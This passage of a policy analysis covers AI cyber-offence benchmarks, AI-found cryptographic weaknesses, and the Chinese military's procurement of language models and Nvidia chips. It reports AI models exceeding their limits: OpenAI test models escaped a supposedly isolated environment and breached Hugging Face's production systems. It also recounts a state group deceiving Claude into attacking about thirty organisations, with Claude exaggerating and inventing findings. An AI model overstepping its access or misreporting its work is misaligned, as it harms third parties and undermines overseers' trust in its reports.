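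The short test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at this work, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

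Kimi K3's 32 percent therefore came entirely from partial credit. A skilled person would still have to finish each exploit, so the difference between 0 and 20 probably matters more to an intelligence agency than the overall score.

The range, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, while the two most reliable American models finished six in ten and seven in ten.

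These samples are small. If two models were equally good, ten runs each would still produce a split at least as uneven as one against six about 6 percent of the time. A model that succeeded on 7 percent of such flaws would score 0 out of 41 about 5 percent of the time. But the results all point in the same direction, so the gap is very likely real, though its size is uncertain.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. The Last Ones, a simulated network, is easier to attack than a real one in some ways. It has no defenders, it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal.

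### Is it a gap in computing power?

Chips may explain part of the gap, but the assessment does not report any model's training compute, and the models differ in other ways too.

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so a hacker who subscribed to one of those models would probably do worse than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Testing the American models without these safeguards may be fairer for a comparison between states, because an American agency could perhaps obtain a model without them, and the PLA can download Kimi K3.

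The assessment's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench, which covers one piece of software, so its margin of error is wider than for the other models. A model trained on little data about browsers would score below its general cyber ability on this benchmark. The result on the range makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap.

Training methods may matter as well. The technology site The Decoder suggests, in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could explain the gap. That is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many requests for offensive work, which would leave few good answers to train on.

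The best evidence on how training data affects cyber ability comes from Moonshot. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice environments. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version that kept the material.

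Converting the scores to odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) gives a rough idea of the size of that effect. The table compares that effect with the difference between two models from one company on AISI's expert-level tasks, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| What differs | Lower score | Higher score | Odds multiplied by |
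|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | 48.6% | 68.6% | 2.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with cyber data removed and kept | 81.0% | 90.5% | 2.2 |

Leaving out one kind of training data lowered the performance of Moonshot's model by about as much as GPT-5.4 trails GPT-5.5. The two gaps were measured on different tests, so their similarity is partly coincidence. But it suggests that two laboratories with identical chips could differ that much in cyber ability because they chose different training data. Kimi K3's result of zero on the most severe outcome is therefore weak evidence of how much a shortage of chips limits a model's cyber ability.

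Moonshot's filtering also limits the Chinese state less than it limits the public, because the company evidently had a stronger version to test against, and Beijing could ask for it.

### How quickly the frontier has moved

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the country's signals-intelligence agency, reported that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, so the number doubled about every seven months. A full attempt cost about £65.

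The NCSC also found that no public model finished the attack. Performance dropped sharply on tasks with little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Defenders could detect the models' activity fairly easily.

Some of this went out of date within weeks. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault didn't cut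 short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

This is the most striking public comparison of a stronger and a weaker model, and both are OpenAI's. A range only measures whether a model reaches the goal, so a moderate improvement in skill can take a model from always failing to always succeeding. If a chip restriction left a rival one model behind at that point, the rival would lack the whole capability for a while. But OpenAI presumably changed its data and methods as well as its compute between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

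AISI's test also left out much of what protects a real organisation. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One of Windows' protective features was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The models also ran without their cyber safeguards. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

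The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Running these models is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Renting computing power just below the November 2026 threshold would provide roughly 90 billion tokens a day, enough for about 1,200 such attempts, if a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could do the work. A state that already has a good enough model therefore needs few chips to use it for hacking, and restrictions mainly affect whether a state can get such a model.

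### Open-weight models a few months behind

In summer 2026 AISI measured how long the best closed models stay ahead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed most like it:

- On short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before.
- On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, released five months before.
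- On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. At list prices, a full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both open models.

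An intelligence agency that runs a model on its own machines can remove the safeguards, train the model further on its own material and use it unobserved. The scores do not reflect these advantages.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) bases the strong conclusion in its title on this progress. Uren wrote the article while the US order restricting Anthropic's models was in force. That month the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep the most powerful offensive abilities in friendly hands.

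The open models that AISI tested matched only closed models released before April. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. If open models stayed as far behind closed ones as they were in AISI's tests, one should have matched the April models between August and November. Kimi K3 came out before August, but it finished The Last Ones once, only three months after AISI reported the first success. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out between August and November, but Moonshot had deliberately weakened it.

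Even a lag of four months can be useful. AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar models become available without safeguards. An attacker can use the same months to break into a network and leave a way back in. The lead would then still have an effect after the rival had an equally good model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

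Tests only show what models can do in a laboratory, but in September 2025 Anthropic detected a real espionage campaign that relied largely on Claude. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's report from that November, as summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, the group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and had it attack roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

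Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. Outside analysts noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the new element was the volume of work and the way the group organised it.

If a model does 80 to 90 percent of the work, the same staff can in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. Having to check the model's claims reduces that gain. If checking takes people another 10 percent of the original effort, they would spend 20 to 30 percent of the original time on each target and could attack only 3.3 to 5 times as many. A model that produced fewer made-up findings could therefore be much more useful to the group than a faster one.

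In this campaign, Claude mostly saved the hackers labour. A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without it, so the campaign is better evidence that a model increases the amount of work hackers can do than that it gives them new abilities.

The campaign also shows a way around chip controls. The group didn't need a Chinese model or any restricted chips, because it could rent Claude, an American model running on American chips. It may have chosen Claude because it was better than the Chinese models of the time, or only because it was convenient. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring Claude's use, and would have had nothing to detect if the group had run a model from downloaded weights instead.

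In July 2026 a stronger system reached a real target by accident. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", and blame the people who failed to isolate the test. The incident shows that abilities measured on cyber ranges can carry over to a real company's network.

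### Weaknesses in the cryptography now in use

The finding with the greatest potential value to a military concerns the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they were always there. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

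Three days earlier, US security agencies had referred to the discoveries without naming the companies (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the new standards faster. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He said Britain had learned of it through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

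A code can be weakened and still be impractical to break. Suppose that breaking a code took 2^128 steps and a new method cut this to 2^100. The code would be over 200 million times weaker, but a machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to break it. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said how much easier their findings make an attack.

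A practical break in a common encryption algorithm would be extremely valuable to a signals-intelligence agency, which collects and reads other countries' communications. It could let the agency read the traffic of everyone who uses the algorithm, whereas hacking gives access to one network at a time. Hacking also leaves traces that the network's owner may find, while an agency that only listens leaves nothing on the target's machines.

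It would also work on old messages. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read when they can, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Changing the algorithm protects future messages but not those already stored.

Cryptography also lets a machine use digital signatures to check that an order or a software update comes from its owner. Someone who could forge those signatures might be able to issue false orders or updates. The NSA's warning covers systems for military command and control, weapons equipment and intelligence. The agency asks their owners to prioritize signatures on firmware, the software built into hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that some of these protections may be difficult or impossible to update after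 purchase, so owners may have to replace the equipment.

A lead of a few months could matter more here than in almost any other use of a language model. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If Chinese laboratories are six to eight months behind, they could find the same weaknesses between June and August 2027, just after the two companies finish and probably well before slower organisations do. These dates are rough because the discoveries came some months before the announcement, and nobody outside the companies can compare the models that made them with Chinese ones.

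The discoveries are suggestive evidence that more compute leads to militarily useful results, because two of the American companies with the most chips made them. The evidence is only suggestive while the methods are secret, since a good mathematician using a smaller model might have found the same weaknesses. Every other laboratory can also now learn from the announcement that there is something to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

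### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Most successful attacks don't need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI campaigns seen so far exploited familiar failings, such as default passwords and unpatched software. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses, and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

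Against an ordinary company with poor security, an open-weight model may do nearly as well as the best closed one, and withholding chips would prevent little harm. The results on Zero Energy suggest that the strongest models add most against well-defended networks. Those are also the networks that armed forces and intelligence agencies most want to get into, so chip restrictions are easier to justify as a defence against military espionage than against cybercrime.

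Defenders use the same abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google says the discovery allowed the flaw to be fixed before anyone exploited it. IBM found that organisations that use AI extensively in security save over $2 million per breach on average, though they are probably better run in other ways too. During OpenAI's accidental intrusion, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

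Defenders also have an advantage, because repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker at once. But once a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, which is hard for a hospital with old equipment and perhaps harder for a navy whose ships are at sea for months.

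The balance therefore probably differs between organisations. A large bank or technology company can afford the best models and the staff to act on what they find, while a poorer organisation faces stronger attackers with much the same defences as before. Woodward and Rogoyski also apply this to countries, noting that government users in allied states lost access when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 to comply with the US order. By the same reasoning, chip restrictions could make China's networks easier to attack and its hackers less capable. This would give the United States a second military benefit, which officials seldom mention in public.

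A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that once both sides have similar tools, the advantage will move to whatever people can still do better than AI. Its examples are niche skills, operations that combine hacking with physical action, and the use of insiders. It also notes that China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding flaws.

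## What is known of the Chinese military's use of language models and American chips?

American evidence is plentiful for the argument's fourth link, from a capable model to the armed forces, because officials have talked publicly about Claude and Maven. The PLA says much less about its software, so most of what outsiders know about its use of language models and American chips comes from its advertisements for suppliers.

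### What a procurement notice can show

The PLA's procurement website posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 study, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Some are requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid, and others announce who won.

The largest public study of the requests is *China’s Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves.

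CSET's collection of procurement requests probably covers fewer than 9,000 projects, because it includes notices of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders, and a single project could appear several times. CSET also defines AI broadly enough to include virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data storage. It doesn't count how many requests involve language models, because many are vague or combine several techniques.

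A request also may not lead to a working system, because the unit may find no supplier, the supplier may fail to deliver, or the product may not work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, spread over 1,560 winning organisations. These awards don't match the requests one to one, so the totals don't show that about a third of requests succeeded. An award is better evidence than a request because it shows that a unit chose a supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier delivered. Probasco and her colleagues say they have no information on how well any of the systems perform.

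The public notices are also a skewed sample. CSET thinks the PLA publishes them partly to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry, so they probably over-represent commercial technology and small experiments. Most have modest budgets and deadlines of three to six months. They don't include secret programmes, and CSET found no requests for major weapons systems. If the PLA were training its own large language model, the notices might well not mention it.

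Outsiders can't easily check CSET's reading of the requests. The originals are no longer online, and CSET leaves out citations to individual documents because they are sensitive.

### What the PLA wants language models for

Most of the requests that CSET describes in *China's Military AI Wish List* are for AI other than language models, such as software that identifies submarines from sonar or recognises faces at the gates of a base. A few are for language models. One unit wanted a model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse the targets of influence operations. Another wanted one to spot early signs of a disease outbreak. Several units asked for machine translation, including from Ukrainian.

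The collection ends in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous. During 2025 DeepSeek's name began to appear regularly in procurement documents. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that contained explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek.

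The most detailed examples come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, CSET, April 2026). The table lists the main ones, with a dash where the paper mentions no model or no American chip.

| Date | What the unit wanted | Model | American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a rented supercomputer | – | V100 or A100 |
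| March 2025 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek and others | – |
| May 2025 | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen H100s |
| July 2025 | A server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system" | – | H20 |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | – |
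| Not given | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | – |
| Not given | "Psychological attack" and propaganda | DeepSeek | – |

The August 2025 request resembles what American analysts do with Claude in Maven. In the request for controlling unmanned vehicles, the language model might only turn a commander's order into a list of tasks for ordinary software. The cyber range in Anhui province is for training and testing, so that request shows an interest in AI-assisted hacking, not an actual attack.

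McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller study of the PLA's language-model purchases, but the reports CSET listed for September 2026 were on other subjects.

There is less evidence that anyone in the Chinese military uses these systems routinely. The Jamestown Foundation says some pilot projects are under way. It also quotes a senior engineer who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, who said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, but he works for a state aircraft company, not the PLA. *Artificial Eyes*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes only that the PLA has "likely" procured generative AI for intelligence work.

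Chinese military researchers make bolder claims in their papers, some of which look unreliable. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one paper says DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. Experts at an artillery academy reportedly contrast DeepSeek's enormous R1 model with the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either model takes up 671 gigabytes, far more than a small drone's computer could hold. The researchers may have meant the much smaller models that DeepSeek also publishes. Even so, papers like these are better evidence that researchers are enthusiastic than that the military has put such systems into service.

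### Models trained by civilian laboratories

McFaul and Bresnick distinguish two ways in which American chips can help the PLA. A civilian laboratory can train a model on the chips and the PLA can then adopt the model, or the PLA can buy or rent the chips itself. A policy that blocked one would not necessarily affect the other.

There is fairly good evidence that the PLA uses language models trained on American chips. PLA units have asked for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek, and DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found that developers trained over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. A PLA unit that adopted a Chinese model in those years therefore almost certainly got one trained with foreign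 chips. This share may now be falling, as Zhipu and others turn to Huawei's chips.

McFaul and Bresnick infer from this that slowing China's laboratories would also slow the PLA. That follows only if the PLA's work needs the newest models. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 wanted to use models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest available, so a six-month delay in the newest models would hardly have mattered to it. Such a delay could matter much more to the unit that wanted "intelligent attack", because the newest models have become much better at hacking.

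The PLA also buys from private companies that build DeepSeek's models into finished products. These companies have won most of the PLA's contracts for such tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation, perhaps because state-owned firms are slower to take up new technology. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company cleared to work on classified projects. It bases its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and advertises the systems' domestic components.

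A system of this kind contains no American hardware, but its model may well have been trained on Nvidia chips, and training is the most demanding part of the work. Inspecting the PLA's server rooms would therefore reveal little about how much the PLA had gained from American chips.

### Chips that the PLA buys or rents

The PLA was ordering American chips before the 2022 export controls. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), CSET examined 24 contracts from 2020 and identified 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. It found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. CSET thought that restricting only military buyers would probably fail because the PLA bought through so many intermediaries. It proposed controls based on what a chip can do, and BIS adopted controls of that kind in October 2022.

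The requests continued after that. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of the records name a specific chip.

| Chip | Records that name it | When the US restricted sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
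| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

These totals cover all seven years. The A100 went on sale in 2020, so some of its 177 records may predate the restrictions. But the H100 went on sale only around the time the restrictions began, so most of its 58 records are probably records of attempts to get a chip that no American company could sell to China without a licence.

The buyers included the PLA's Rocket Force, Air Force and Cyberspace Force. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit seeking servers with A100-class chips required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program. This military use of restricted chips involves no language model. The same chips can also run physical simulations, so a military buyer who requests Nvidia hardware may not want it for AI.

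The title of WireScreen's study claims that the PLA has been acquiring the chips. John Costello, who wrote the study, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, according to Thubron in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. However, The Wire China notes that the same records do not show whether controlled items reached the military.

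Other evidence makes it very likely that some institutions tied to the Chinese military have obtained American chips. Reuters found that Chinese military institutions had filed 35 patents referring to Nvidia hardware such as the A100, according to The Decoder's *China's military uses domestic AI models like Deepseek and Alibaba's Qwen*. Several blacklisted institutions say on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. In 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy, a supplier that had won a contract with a Cyberspace Force unit, for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernisation.

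Universities are another route to restricted chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. The buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, where American officials were less likely to notice them. Bloomberg found at least seven universities with military ties that wanted Nvidia's H200, but could not tell whether any had obtained it. 吳's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告：中國自製晶片難滿足軍方需求 仍求輝達AI晶片* reported in November 2026 that one of the seven, Northwestern Polytechnical University, had obtained H200s and also rented computing power.

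### The suppliers

WireScreen traced 374 firms behind the transactions, from large public companies to one-employee firms that existed only to bid on contracts from a single blacklisted buyer. Some switched from trading food to distributing chips on the day they changed their names. One PLA unit was promised four Nvidia workstations as part of a building contract, according to The Wire China.

*Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (The Wire China, 2026) compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records. It found that at least 23 of them had won bids since 2022 to supply institutions that the United States had blacklisted for military ties. The contracts averaged about $250,000, and not all of them included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that members don't necessarily receive chips.

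The controls have caused the PLA some trouble, even with so many suppliers. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages among suppliers and higher costs at every stage.

Renting time on chips avoids much of the difficulty of buying them. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for time on AI chips in data centres run by Paratera, a Chinese company. Renting involves no shipment that customs officers could stop, and the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover chips already in a Chinese data centre.

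This $2.8 million contract could provide far more computing than most of the hardware purchases in the records. In its report on V3, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800. At that price, $2.8 million buys 1.4 million hours. At 40 percent of an H800's peak speed, those hours yield about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training run. Many units would presumably share the hours over a long period, so probably nobody used them to train such a model.

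### What sixteen H100s can do

The request of May 2025 is the only one in the table that mentions both a language model and restricted chips. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so sixteen of them at 40 percent of their peak speed perform

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations:

(3.3 × 10^24) / (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 5.2 × 10^8 seconds, or more than sixteen years

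The laboratory could not have trained a model of that size in any useful time, even if it had received every chip it asked for.

The main obstacle to running a model is memory. A parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, at 80 gigabytes each, so the laboratory could run several copies of the 70-billion-parameter model at once. It could also run the full DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters that take one byte each in DeepSeek's published version.

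Even at a tenth of their peak speed, sixteen H100s running the 70-billion-parameter model could also process nearly a billion tokens a day, or about 100,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each. This assumes that each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations.

Adapting the model to military material, known as fine-tuning, takes little computing as well. Suppose the laboratory has a billion tokens of its own reports and manuals, which would be a very large collection. One pass of training takes

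6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

which the sixteen chips could finish in about 18 hours. Memory is tighter, because adjusting every parameter takes about 16 bytes for each one, or 1,120 gigabytes in all. Developers often avoid this by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest alone, which takes far less.

A small purchase of chips is therefore of little use for training a language model but enough for running and adapting one. To stop the PLA from using language models, chip export controls would have to intercept almost every server. That is unrealistic because each server fits in a van and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. The controls are much more likely to prevent the PLA from assembling thousands of American chips in one place.

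Civilian laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need large clusters to train the models that the PLA could use, and the PLA's small chip purchases can't replace those clusters. Restrictions on these companies can therefore slow the PLA's access to new models. If the PLA gets its models from civilian laboratories, its best model will usually trail the American frontier by at least the laboratories' estimated lag of six to eight months, plus the time it takes to adopt a new model.

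One contract might be an exception to the pattern of small purchases. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA academy, awarded $55 million to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 machines, the largest deal that WireScreen documents. If the academy spent all the money on H100-class chips at $30,000 each, it would get about 1,800. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in under two months. This is an upper limit on the computing power the contract could provide for AI, because a cluster also needs networking, storage and ordinary processors, and the academy has long used supercomputers for other work. Still, the PLA may be able to train its own models as well as run other people's.

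### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the worry is misplaced. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. An Nvidia spokesman made the same case to The Wire China, comparing the PLA's use of American chips to the American military relying on Chinese technology. The argument seems plausible, since a foreign supplier could hide a weakness in a chip or cut off repairs and updates in a war.

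PLA documents contradict part of this. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA is "aggressively" seeking American chips, according to Bresnick. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The commission cites procurement records for the same years as WireScreen's, so its conclusion may not be independent confirmation.

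Other documents support Huang. Many of the requests in CSET's collection require domestic technology, and companies such as 100 Trust have built a business on meeting that requirement. Five years earlier, in 2020, CSET could find no PLA orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. But WireScreen found that military units often tried to put Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchases would look domestic on paper.

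Huang is wrong that the PLA would avoid American chips, at least for research and for some cyber units, but his claim that it could manage without them is much stronger. Nvidia dismisses the quantities as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", which seems too low. Thubron reports that many of the records concern a single server with eight chips. If each of WireScreen's 540 records led to the delivery of one such server, the total would be about 4,300 chips over seven years. Huawei expects to produce hundreds of times that total in 2026 alone, and the total is less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

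The PLA's requests for American chips probably reflect a preference more than a shortage. Researchers know Nvidia's software, and much existing code would need changes to run on anything else. Losing the chips would delay a military laboratory's work and reduce performance somewhat, but Beijing could give it Huawei chips ahead of civilian customers. The commission disagrees, and says Chinese chips still lag too far behind to satisfy the military. That argument is more convincing for large training runs than for a server that translates documents.

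On 1 December 2026 Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a critical commentary on the testimony, says Chinese companies and the Chinese military now hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The figure is almost useless for judging Huang's claim because it combines the two groups, and the contracts found so far suggest that the military's direct share is small.

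Even if the PLA removed every Nvidia chip from its buildings, it could still run models that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips. Huang's security objection is much weaker for models, because the PLA can inspect and test a model's weights and run them on a machine with no connection to the outside world.

### Can the model channel be closed?

Once a laboratory has published a model's weights, nobody can keep that model from the PLA. DeepSeek-V3's terms prohibit military use, yet PLA units have publicly requested systems built on DeepSeek's models. These requests don't necessarily violate DeepSeek's terms, because some of its other models have no such restriction.

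Chinese military researchers have also adapted American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes their use of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Recorded Future thinks it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request is probably also derived from Llama, since DeepSeek made a model of that size by training Llama on answers from R1. The PLA laboratory may therefore have been planning to run an American model, refined in China, on American chips.

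Chip restrictions can only affect models that don't exist yet. If they delayed every new Chinese model by four months, the PLA would always have the model it could otherwise have had four months earlier. Bresnick accepts something like this when he describes export controls as a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time. The value of those four months depends on how the Pentagon uses them.

The delay also disappears if someone else publishes an equally good model. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American companies had come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and recommended building an American alternative. If that alternative is also open-weight and good enough to replace the Chinese models, the PLA will be able to download it too. The United States would then be restricting the chips that Chinese laboratories need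 while making the kind of model they would have built freely available.

Persuading Chinese laboratories to keep their weights private would not stop the PLA from using their models. Under military-civil fusion, a laboratory could install a private model on the PLA's own servers. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. Because the PLA can ask Zhipu for a copy of a model but would have to steal one from OpenAI, keeping weights private protects American models from the PLA much better than it protects Chinese ones.

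## Do military AI systems need large training clusters?

Sixteen chips are enough to run a large language model but not to train one. Many weapons need no language model. A drone that steers itself into a truck has to recognise a truck, and a far smaller model can learn to do that from pictures.

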